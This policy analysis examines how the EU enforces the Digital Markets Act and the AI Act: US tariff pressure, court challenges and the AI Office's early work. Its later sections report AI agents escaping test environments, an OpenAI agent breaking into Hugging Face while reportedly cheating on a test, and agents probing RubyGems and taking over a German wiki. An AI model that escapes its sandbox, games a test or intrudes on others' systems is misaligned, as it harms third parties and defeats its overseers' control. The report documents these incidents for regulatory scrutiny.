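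Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, tried to measure the effect in *Making Enforcement Negotiable* (2026), a brief for Italy's Istituto Affari Internazionali. He used a database of official DMA documents that researchers in Düsseldorf and Newcastle maintain. He compared the 10.5 months from when the DMA's duties began to apply until Trump took office on 20 January 2025 with the 16.5 months that followed.

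| Documents per month | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All documents | 3.44 | 4.05 | +18% |
| Formal enforcement decisions | 1.34 | 0.85 | −37% |
| Press releases | 1.15 | 1.63 | +42% |

On these figures, the Commission published more but took binding decisions less often. Küsters considers this pattern consistent with political pressure but does not claim it as proof. The database is selective, the period is short, and the Commission's work may have changed because the law matured or because it had too few staff.

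The 37% fall is weak evidence that the underlying rate of decisions changed, because the monthly rates imply only about 14 formal decisions in each period. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in four. The first period also includes March 2024, when the Commission opened five cases at once. If the database counts openings as decisions, those cases may have raised the earlier rate.

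Küsters stopped counting in mid-May 2026, two months before the Commission adopted four binding decisions on Google within eight days. Adding each decision to the database as one record would shrink the fall to less than 30%. He also found 12 records of public workshops before the inauguration and four after it. But the Commission held six workshops in June and July 2025 alone, so the database must omit some or group several into one record.

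Küsters writes that the Commission had prepared a substantial fine against Google over search but did not issue it, reportedly because commissioners intervened after American diplomatic pressure. His source is a newspaper article by Max von Thun, which is not neutral, since its headline accuses von der Leyen of endangering European sovereignty. A senior EU official told The Guardian that the timing of the fine had nothing to do with tariffs.

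Complexity could explain much of the delay in the search case, where officials had to examine many kinds of results and assess a series of redesigns. It is a less convincing explanation for Google Play, because that case took more than twice as long as the Apple case even though both began on the same day, concerned the same duty and centred on contract terms and fees. Google's continuing offers may account for some of the difference, but the Commission fined Apple while Apple was still proposing changes.

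Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*, summarising a September 2026 Financial Times report, quotes an unnamed European official as saying that Brussels avoids needless provocation over technology. According to the same report, Trump's threats had influenced the handling of cases against American companies for 18 months and divided the Commission. Anthony Whelan, the EU's most senior competition official, denied that political pressure keeps Brussels from opening investigations. His denial does not rule out that pressure affects when the Commission finishes a case or how large a fine it imposes.

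Political caution probably lengthened the Google cases but did not stop them. The Commission fined Apple and Meta three months after Trump took office, and it fined Google during trade talks. Nobody outside the Commission can say how many of the 28 months were due to politics, or whether the fines would otherwise have been higher.

Some delay may be lawful. Küsters accepts that the Commission can decide which cases to take first, but argues that it may not decline to act on a confirmed breach for reasons unrelated to the DMA. To have a measure annulled on that ground, a challenger would have to show that an improper purpose was the only or main reason for it. This would be hard to prove, because the evidence would consist largely of private conversations between commissioners.

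The European Parliament had become impatient before the fines. Between March and September 2025, its members' questions about the DMA were mostly about whether the law was hurting businesses and consumers. From November 2025, Küsters finds, members asked whether particular companies were complying. In its resolution of 30 April 2026, Parliament expressed concern about pressure from other countries to weaken the DMA and insisted that the EU must remain free to enforce its own rules. It called on the Commission to use every available tool, including inspections, interim measures and daily penalties, and to meet even non-binding deadlines. It also criticised Google's treatment of rivals in search and asked the Commission not to wait for American courts before acting on Apple's fees.

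The resolution does not bind the Commission, and it contains no evidence that pressure had changed any particular decision. It did make further delay politically harder, and the Commission imposed the fines 12 weeks later.

### The American charge of discrimination

The EU's standard reply is that its laws apply equally to every company. The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* reports that the EU responded this way when members of Congress asked for a Section 301 case. The wording of the laws supports this reply, but the reply does not fully answer the objection.

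A rule that doesn't mention nationality can still be written to fall mainly on foreigners. The EU's legislators chose which services to regulate and how large a company must be, knowing which companies those choices would cover. Six of the seven gatekeepers are American, and the seventh, ByteDance, is Chinese. All four DMA fines and all four specification decisions concern American companies. The list of regulated services does not include music streaming, in which Sweden's Spotify is a world leader.

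The duties can also cost more than the fines. Google must give competitors access to Android features and search data that it spent years developing. Greer calls this forced technology transfer. He also contrasts the fines with a large state-backed loan to Airbus, arguing that the EU supports its own champion while it penalises American ones. ITIF (2026) argues that a country may respond when its partner's rules "disproportionately burden the other's leading firms". Section 301 does not require proof of discrimination, because it also covers practices that the US considers unreasonable.

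Some of the American objections have good answers. The law's size thresholds follow from its purpose, since a small app store has little power over developers. Many of the companies that benefit from the law are also American, including Epic Games and Microsoft. An American jury also found against Google over its Play billing rules, so Europeans are not alone in objecting to such conduct.

The charge is therefore more convincing against the choice of services than against the decisions on Google. There is no European-owned gatekeeper, so the Commission cannot yet show from its own record that it would be as harsh with a European-owned company that broke the same rules.

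### Tariffs and the supervision of AI models

The AI Office is exposed to the same pressure because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade agreements for the EU. A decision against a large American developer would go to commissioners worried about tariffs on cars. Google is subject to both the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, and most of its main competitors in frontier AI are also American.

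During the 2025 trade talks, US officials repeatedly denounced the AI Act together with the DMA and the Digital Services Act (Euronews, 2025). Their complaints in July 2026 were mainly about fines and the DMA, and Greer's statement does not mention the AI Act. The first AI Act fine on an American model provider could change that focus.

The charge of discrimination would be harder to make, though, because the AI Act also binds France's Mistral and any Chinese developer that offers its models in the EU, whatever their market power. American companies build most of the strongest models, so they may still receive most of the attention, but the AI Office could point to European companies with the same duties.

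Tariffs would mostly hurt businesses that have nothing to do with AI. They apply to goods, whereas a developer in California supplies its model to Europeans over the internet. The ITIF report on retaliation ends with a list of luxury goods and vehicles. American importers would pay the tariffs, and European manufacturers would lose sales or cut their prices. Those manufacturers would have a strong reason to ask their governments to restrain the Commission.

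A retaliatory US tariff could involve far more money than an AI Act fine. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the US in 2024, and an extra tariff of 5 percentage points on half of that would come to about €13 billion a year. The largest possible AI Act fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. A government that considered only the money would not risk the tariff to collect the fine, but the fine is meant to make the developer reduce a danger.

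Washington can also target services. USTR has threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral, the software company SAP and the delivery group DHL, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral, Europe's best-known AI developer, could thus lose American business because of a decision against a competitor.

American tariffs can make the Commission less willing to enforce the AI Act, but they cannot repeal it, cancel a fine or release a provider from its duty to answer an information request. Under the DMA, outsiders could see that the Google cases had run more than a year past the 12-month target. The AI Act sets no target period for the Commission to request that a provider reduce a risk, so a politically motivated delay would be much harder to notice.

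## Court challenges and how long they take

Apple, Meta, Google and ByteDance have all taken DMA decisions to court. The EU courts have ruled in three disputes so far, all about whether a company's services make it a gatekeeper, and the Commission won nearly everything. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a DMA fine or a specification decision. Companies have to obey those decisions while their challenges are pending.

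### How a challenge works

A company first asks the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision. It must do so within two months and ten days of receiving the decision, and companies tend to use all of that time. Apple received its designation on 6 September 2023 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *General Court dismissed Apple’s challenges to gatekeeper designation*, sued on 16 November. The losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026) explains.

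Challenging a Commission decision in court does not suspend it. A company that disputes a fine can pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, and it gets back anything it paid if it wins. A company ordered to change a product must do so unless a judge temporarily suspends the order (interim relief).

Judges decide for themselves what the law means. They also check whether the Commission followed the procedure, got the facts right and explained its reasoning. They normally overturn its complex economic or technical assessments only if it made a manifest error. However, they can replace the Commission's fine with their own figure, even a higher one. The AI Act gives them the same power over fines on model providers.

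### The cases so far

| Case | Commission decision | Challenge filed | Position in early December 2026 | Time since filing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance: TikTok's designation | September 2023 | 16 November 2023 | General Court ruled for the Commission, 17 July 2024 | 8 months |
| ByteDance: appeal | | 26 September 2024 | Pending at the Court of Justice | 26 months so far |
| Meta: designation for Messenger and Marketplace | September 2023 | November 2023 | Commission won on Messenger and lost on Marketplace, 3 June 2026 | Almost 31 months |
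| Apple: designation for the App Store and iOS | September 2023 | 16 November 2023 | Commission won, 8 July 2026 | Almost 32 months |
| Apple: interoperability specifications | March 2025 | Late May 2025 | No known ruling | 18 months so far |
| Apple: App Store fine | April 2025 | July 2025 | No known ruling | 17 months so far |
| Meta: advertising fine | April 2025 | July 2025 | No known ruling | 17 months so far |
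| Google: specifications on Android and search data | July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | Pending, with a request for interim relief | 2 months so far |

ByteDance got its first ruling quickly because the General Court gave it an expedited trial. According to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling*, the court considered the legal issues new, complex and of general interest, and the case urgent. The two ordinary designation cases took almost four times as long.

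Some of these disputes may continue. Meta and Apple could both appeal against their 2026 rulings, but it is unclear whether either did, or whether Google has challenged its July fines. Macfarlanes discussed Google's fines in November without mentioning a challenge.

### ByteDance and the burden of proof

ByteDance was the only gatekeeper that did not meet the EU turnover test, so the Commission relied on its worldwide market value. ByteDance argued that most of this value came from China and was a poor measure of its impact in Europe. The General Court disagreed, as Kroet (2024) reported in *TikTok must comply with EU Digital Markets Act*. The court considered that a high market value combined with many European users showed financial strength and the potential to earn money from those users.

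ByteDance also described TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet, whose imitations, Reels and Shorts, were growing fast. The judges accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had since consolidated its position.

The more general question is how much a company must prove to escape designation. The court allowed arguments without figures if they related directly to the DMA's numerical thresholds, but it let the Commission disregard arguments about the law's broader aims. On appeal, ByteDance argues that it only had to "call into question" its gatekeeper status, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*).

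The Court of Justice heard the appeal in May 2026 before its Grand Chamber, the larger panel it uses for important cases. ByteDance's lawyers warned that the presumptions were catching growing companies that still had to fight for market share. The Commission answered that the law exists to stop platforms before they become untouchable, as Courthouse News reported.

On 15 October, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing ByteDance's appeal. He reasoned that TikTok can still be an important gateway even if people also use other social networks. Judges follow such opinions in around four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, so ByteDance will probably lose.

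A ByteDance victory could be of only limited help to an AI developer, because the AI Act requires a provider to "demonstrate" that its model is an exception. That sounds harder than calling a presumption into question, as the Digital Markets Act requires.

### Apple's argument in the wrong case

Apple used its designation case to attack the interoperability duty itself. It argued that the duty was disproportionate and interfered with its right to property, according to FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026). (FSFE, the Free Software Foundation Europe, took part in the case on the Commission's side.)

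The General Court did not consider that argument. A company challenging a decision can also challenge a general rule only if the rule is the decision's legal basis or is directly connected with it. The Commission had designated Apple under Article 3 of the DMA, while the interoperability duty is in Article 6(7). In the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026), the judges accepted that Apple would not have had the duty without the designation, but held that this was not enough because the duty came from the DMA itself and the designation decision did not rely on Article 6(7).

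Apple complained that it could not contest the rule until the Commission found a breach. The judges pointed out that Apple could instead ask for a specification decision and, if the Commission issued one, challenge both that decision and the underlying rule.

This answer is reasonable, but Apple had waited almost 32 months for it. By then, Apple had already repeated the argument in its case against the specification on developers' requests, according to *Civil Society Role Grows in EU’s DMA Case Against Apple* (Kirkwood, 2026). In that case, Apple also argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and imposed unjustified deadlines. The court admitted FSFE to the case only in May 2026, about a year after Apple filed it, which suggests that a judgment is not close. *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled in July.

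Apple argued in court that it runs five separate App Stores, for iPhones, iPads, watches, Macs and televisions, and that only the iPhone store met the DMA's thresholds. The court treated them as one service because they all have the same purpose, connecting app developers with users. The judges held that Apple's evidence about how often people used each store and what they downloaded did not change that purpose.

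Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Rejects Apple’s Appeal on its Designation Decision* criticises the court for deferring to the Commission without making clear what evidence would be enough, and attributes Apple's defeat partly to a lack of evidence. I think the ruling is harsher than this suggests, because more statistics of the same kind would not have helped Apple.

Meta's case shows that this deference has limits. The General Court annulled the Marketplace designation because the Commission had ignored changes Meta made in mid-2023 and had not explained itself adequately, as Channels TV's *EU Court Hands Meta Partial Win Over Tech Rules* (2026) reports. But the Commission had already dropped the designation in April 2025 after Marketplace fell below the user threshold. CNA's *Meta loses challenge against EU gatekeeper label for Messenger* calls that part of the ruling largely academic.

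### Eight years for Google's Android case

Competition cases can take much longer. In July 2018 the Commission fined Google about €4.34 billion for using contracts with phone makers and mobile operators to protect its search engine. The General Court upheld most of the decision in September 2022 but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. According to Mondaq, the Court of Justice rejected Google's appeal on 2 July 2026, almost eight years after the Commission's decision.

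Much of the argument was about how to prove that Google's contracts harmed competition. Google wanted the Commission to show that the contracts could shut out a rival as efficient as Google, and to work out what would have happened without them. The Court of Justice held that neither is always necessary.

Since the DMA requires no such proof, its fines should be quicker to defend, but no judgment has confirmed this yet. The DMA cases decided so far are about designation, so they are a poor comparison with a fine based on years of market evidence.

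If Apple's and Meta's challenges to their fines take as long as Apple's designation case, the General Court will rule around March 2028. If an appeal then takes as long as ByteDance's has so far, the final judgment would come in mid-2030 or later.

The Commission may also lose in court. In 2024 the General Court annulled the Commission's €1.49 billion fine on Google over online advertising. The Commission appealed, and in November 2026 an Advocate General criticised the annulment, according to Boursorama's *Coup dur pour Google*. More than seven years after the fine, Google still does not know whether it must pay.

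### When a company must obey

People often treat the wait for a final judgment as if it were a wait for compliance. Google had 90 days to end the conduct in the Android case, and in October 2018 it introduced new contracts for phone makers in Europe. It could dispute the law for almost eight years, but it had to change the contracts within about three months. (Whether the new contracts did much for competition is a separate question.)

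Companies have also made changes under the DMA while their court challenges were pending. TikTok's owner says it took measures to comply before the March 2024 deadline, while its case was pending. The European Commission's 2026 review notes that Meta changed its advertising choices while challenging its fine. Apple has changed its App Store terms while contesting its own fine. That case is separate from the one Apple lost in July, according to Reporter.gr's *Ήττα της Apple στο Ευρωπαϊκό Δικαστήριο για App Store και iOS*.

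The court case did not entitle Apple to delay its new terms until October 2026, and the Commission could have imposed daily penalties in the meantime.

Litigation may still slow compliance indirectly. A company that expects to win has reason to change as little as possible, and officials may be reluctant to impose heavy daily penalties while a court could annul the decision behind them. It is hard to tell how much either effect influenced Apple.

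A company that complies before the courts rule may carry out duties that should not have applied to it. Meta's Marketplace was subject to the DMA's duties for about a year, which the 2026 judgment could not undo.

### Google's request for interim relief

To have a decision suspended, a company must show that it has a credible case, that waiting for the judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests favours suspension. ByteDance asked for a suspension in November 2023 and lost 85 days later because the court found its concerns about confidential information too abstract.

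Google has asked the EU court to suspend the search-data order, but apparently not the Android order. It warned of "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up* reports that a Google spokesperson gave the privacy of European users as the reason.

Macfarlanes thinks the permanence of data sharing may give Google a stronger claim to urgency than ByteDance had. But judges assessing urgency normally count only harm to the applicant, and Google's public argument is mostly about harm to its users. The search engine DuckDuckGo, which specialises in privacy, considers the anonymisation rules sound, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026), but it is not neutral because it competes with Google.

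A case under the Digital Services Act suggests that Google might fail if it asks the EU courts to suspend its obligations during a legal challenge. Amazon wanted to avoid publishing an archive of the advertisements on its site, and the General Court suspended that obligation in 2023. The Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. It accepted that Amazon would probably suffer irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay.

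The first rulings on interim relief for ByteDance and Amazon each took about three months. At that pace, Google would get a first ruling around the end of December 2026, shortly before it has to start sharing data in January.

### Judgments about models that developers have replaced

AI developers replace their models faster than the EU courts normally decide cases. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, at intervals of 14 and 15 months. It has since released new versions every few months. A case as long as Apple's would last longer than those first two intervals combined, and a developer releasing a new version every three months would release about ten before the judgment. Even an expedited case like ByteDance's, which took eight months, would last longer than the time between such releases.

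Developers also retire old models. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, 25 months after its release. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about 16 months.

Suppose the Commission fines a provider in January 2027 because its model gives too much help to people trying to make biological weapons, and restricts the model until the provider strengthens its safeguards. A judgment after 32 months would come in September 2029, when hardly anyone may still use that model. The court could still decide several things:

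- **What the duty means:** If the court explains how much risk reduction the AI Act requires, the answer applies to the provider's newer models and to its competitors.
- **The fine:** The provider still wants its money back, and the court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.
- **The Commission's powers:** The court could settle how much evidence the Commission needs before it restricts a model, which would affect every later case.
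- **The company's procedures:** A dispute about how a provider tests its models or protects their weights remains relevant if it uses the same procedures for the next model.

The judgment could not undo an attack that happened before it was issued. If the restriction was unlawful, the provider would still have lost the months in which its model was competitive. The provider could sue for damages, but it would have to prove that the Commission had committed a sufficiently serious breach of EU law.

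If a regulator orders a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, the interim ruling may therefore matter more than the final judgment. The developer could argue that its model will be worthless by the time it wins, but judges usually treat lost income as reparable unless the company's survival is at stake. A start-up with a single product would have a better chance of showing this than Google would.

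The developer would also have to show that its interests outweigh the public interest in safety. A credible risk of mass casualties should weigh at least as heavily as the public interest that outweighed Amazon's interests, but the Commission would need evidence of that risk within weeks.

The wording of an order also affects how long it stays useful. If an AI order covered only one named model and, unlike the App Store decision, did not ban equivalent conduct, the provider could release a successor with the same weakness. The Commission might then have to start again while the court was still considering the first model.

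## The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's systems. By the end of that month, it had sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies. By 4 December it had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone, although the Commission was planning cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

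### The staff, and what the figure of 36 counts

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, one of the two departments that enforce the DMA. At the end of July, the Office had 145 staff in six units, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Many of them don't work on enforcement, because the Office also promotes the development and adoption of AI in Europe. Enforcement falls mainly to a regulation and compliance unit of 34 people and an AI safety unit of 38.

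News reports in July often gave a smaller number. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only the AI safety unit, A3, which examines how companies assess and reduce systemic risks. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, gives the same unit 37 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told an MEP that the unit had more than 40, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The counts probably come from different dates. None shows how many people can test a model, because the unit also talks to companies and worked on the Code of Practice.

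Together, the two units are about as large as the 80-person team the Commission planned for the DMA, but they also have duties beyond general-purpose models. On 2 December, for example, the EU began to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The AI Office enforces that ban with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

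The AI Office is expanding slowly. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people, in addition to the 38 already in the safety unit. The new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the increase at about 40 posts during 2027. The two units would then have roughly 110 people, fewer than the 150 or more that Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* considers necessary.

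Pay makes recruitment harder. Job advertisements for the Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The safety unit still managed to hire people from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and a background in telecoms policy, but no direct experience of AI safety. That lack of experience may matter less than it seems to, because a case against a large company also takes legal and administrative work.

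### Outside experts and complaint channels

The Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, who supports its work on testing and evaluating models. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel had held its first meeting by the time the new powers began. Its members' experience in areas such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing helps to make up for the Office's small size, but as advisers they cannot run an investigation for it.

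The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three new ways to bring the Office information in confidence:

- Any person or company can use a complaint tool to report breaches by providers of the AI *systems* that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model.
- Downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model, have a separate channel for reporting the model's provider.
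- People who work with providers of AI systems or models can use a whistleblower tool.

The AI Act gives downstream companies the right to complain, and a well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq. These companies are also the most likely to notice missing technical documentation, because they need it for their own products.

A company that another developer's model attacks during a test does not clearly belong to any of these categories. It may never have used the model or known it existed. Such companies can still write to the Office, as can independent security researchers, but the Commission designed no channel specifically for either group. That omission mattered in 2026, because outsiders were the first to discover two of the incidents described below.

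### Who signed the Code of Practice

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares lists as X, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign.

So far Meta's refusal has had no visible consequences for the company. The Commission has not announced any action against it under the rules for models. In August, Euractiv asked Meta and four other developers whether they had received an information request, and none replied immediately (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Meta may be spending more effort than its rivals on explaining its methods to the Office, but that work would not be public.

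The two companies closest to formal proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed the Code in full. Their test models broke into other organisations' systems, so the Commission would have questioned them whether or not they had signed. But signatories did accept a burden that Meta avoided, because the Code sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents, while the AI Act requires only that providers report them "without undue delay".

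### How the Commission learned of the Hugging Face attack

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test on two of its models when an AI agent (a program that uses AI models to carry out long tasks on its own) left the closed test environment and reached the internet. It broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, and compromised part of the infrastructure that runs the service. Stan reports that the agent was trying to cheat on the test. It took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

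Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July, and Hugging Face's chief executive said the company did not suspect malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

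Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack. Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a corporate blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public. The officials were in a better position to know than Benifei, and OpenAI also notified the AI Office under the Act.

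Benifei's broader worry still holds after that correction, because on either account the Commission depended on OpenAI to learn whose models were involved. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an AI agent carried out the attack, but it did not know which model powered the agent, so officials could not have learned from the announcement which provider to call. The Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that OpenAI also supplied nearly all the published facts about the attack. The alliance represents smaller technology companies, which have reason to worry about being the next target.

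The Commission first asked both companies for more information and left open whether it would follow up formally. It could not yet have done much more, because its enforcement powers did not begin until two days after officials spoke to reporters.

### Which incidents a provider has to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reporting to national authorities may have been difficult, since by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for supervising the AI market. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

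The Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Neither deadline clearly applies when a model's unintended behavior causes no measurable harm.

In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

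In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website and used it as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this one either, while The Next Web cites the Commission as saying it had. OpenAI may have filed the report late. Euractiv infers from the overall pattern that the company reads "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which seems right. A narrow reading may be lawful, because the Act does not say exactly how serious an incident must be.

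A second uncertainty concerns models still in testing. The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models not yet on the market, but not testing in the real world. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about what happens when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained, and about whether the law needs updating.

Both sides have a reasonable argument in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released, and it can add that it never meant to test anything in the real world. The Commission can answer that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had to assess and reduce that model's risks and report serious incidents involving it. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during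 internal research.

The Commission's case is probably safest if it relies on Sol. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report this attack but that providers may not have to report future ones. If the attack had involved only the unreleased model, the Commission would have had a much weaker claim to a report, even though the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

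The date of the attack also complicates any fine. OpenAI's duties already applied in July, when the attack happened, but the Commission had no power to punish a breach until 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a fine for the attack would be retroactive. The Commission would avoid that objection if it found that the same weaknesses in OpenAI's testing had continued after 2 August.

### The information requests of August

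The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it sent requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Euractiv was already reporting them on 26 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so this date is probably correct. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

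There were two sets of requests, and they went to different companies for different reasons.

| | Safety and security | Training data and copyright |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models; the Commission did not name them | More than 30 companies |
| Why these companies | Virkkunen said others had already been in close dialogue with the Office | They had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions |
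| What the Office asked | How they protect models from theft, what access outside evaluators get, how they respond to outside safety advice, how they monitor use after release | How they comply with EU copyright rules, and a summary of the content used for training |

The copyright requests are the simpler of the two, because officials can check from their desks whether a company has published the required summary. Many developers had published only cursory information or none at all. The requests directly benefit copyright holders, who cannot easily claim their rights without knowing whether a developer used their work.

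The safety questions matter more for systemic risk, and the answers are harder to judge. Virkkunen said the Office wanted to know how companies prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing a model. A provider can describe good security measures and careful staff procedures in a letter, but an official cannot tell from the letter whether they work. The question about outside evaluators may be the most useful, since the Office could compare the answer with what the evaluators say about their access.

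The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for not replying. This process gave companies a second chance to reply, which fits the Office's preference for starting gently. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to the news site Arab48.

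### From requests to planned proceedings

The Commission continued to press developers in September but took no further known formal steps. Early in the month it urged them to take incident reporting seriously. Later it said it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their methods for aligning and controlling models.

In October, Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two recipients of the Office's questions. Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to the Euronews report, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

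It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic each received one request or two. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* seems to count them among the companies that the Commission contacted in August. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission approached both companies in October about the hacking incidents and asked whether any organisations in the EU had been affected. A general request in August followed by a more specific one in October would fit these reports.

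Virkkunen also suggested that companies' warnings of catastrophe could be partly marketing, but said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. This is sensible advice for a release decision, but it does not address the summer's incidents, in which the models caused trouble during testing and at least one of them was never meant for release.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Its sources were anonymous, and the Commission said only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the replies. The report is plausible given how the Commission has escalated since July, but the plan could still change. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

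There is no public sign that the AI Office has evaluated a model under its new powers, or of a dispute over access to an unreleased model. Such a dispute could arise over a model like Anthropic's Mythos. Dagens PS reports that American export restrictions stopped Mythos because of concern about its cyber capabilities. If a developer is barred from sending a model abroad and has not placed it on the EU market, the AI Office would have little legal basis for demanding to test it, and the developer might not be free to agree.

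### Dialogue first, or early penalties

Before August, the Commission made clear that it preferred dialogue to using its formal powers. An official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It told providers that, in one important way, nothing would change in August. The Office had spent the previous year holding such talks, and Mätzler describes its approach in that period as very cooperative.

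This approach has advantages for a small office. Engineers at an AI company are likely to explain a weakness more freely in a technical meeting than in a letter that lawyers have checked. Informal talks also let officials learn about new models without opening a case for each one. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents, and they might have been less willing to if they had expected an immediate fine.

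A group of researchers and civil-society organisations wanted a firmer start. Before August, they wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve" and arguing that the whole system's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the handful of providers with the most capable models. She thought cyber risks would be a good place to start, but that the Office should not wait for a visible warning before looking at biological risks or loss of control.

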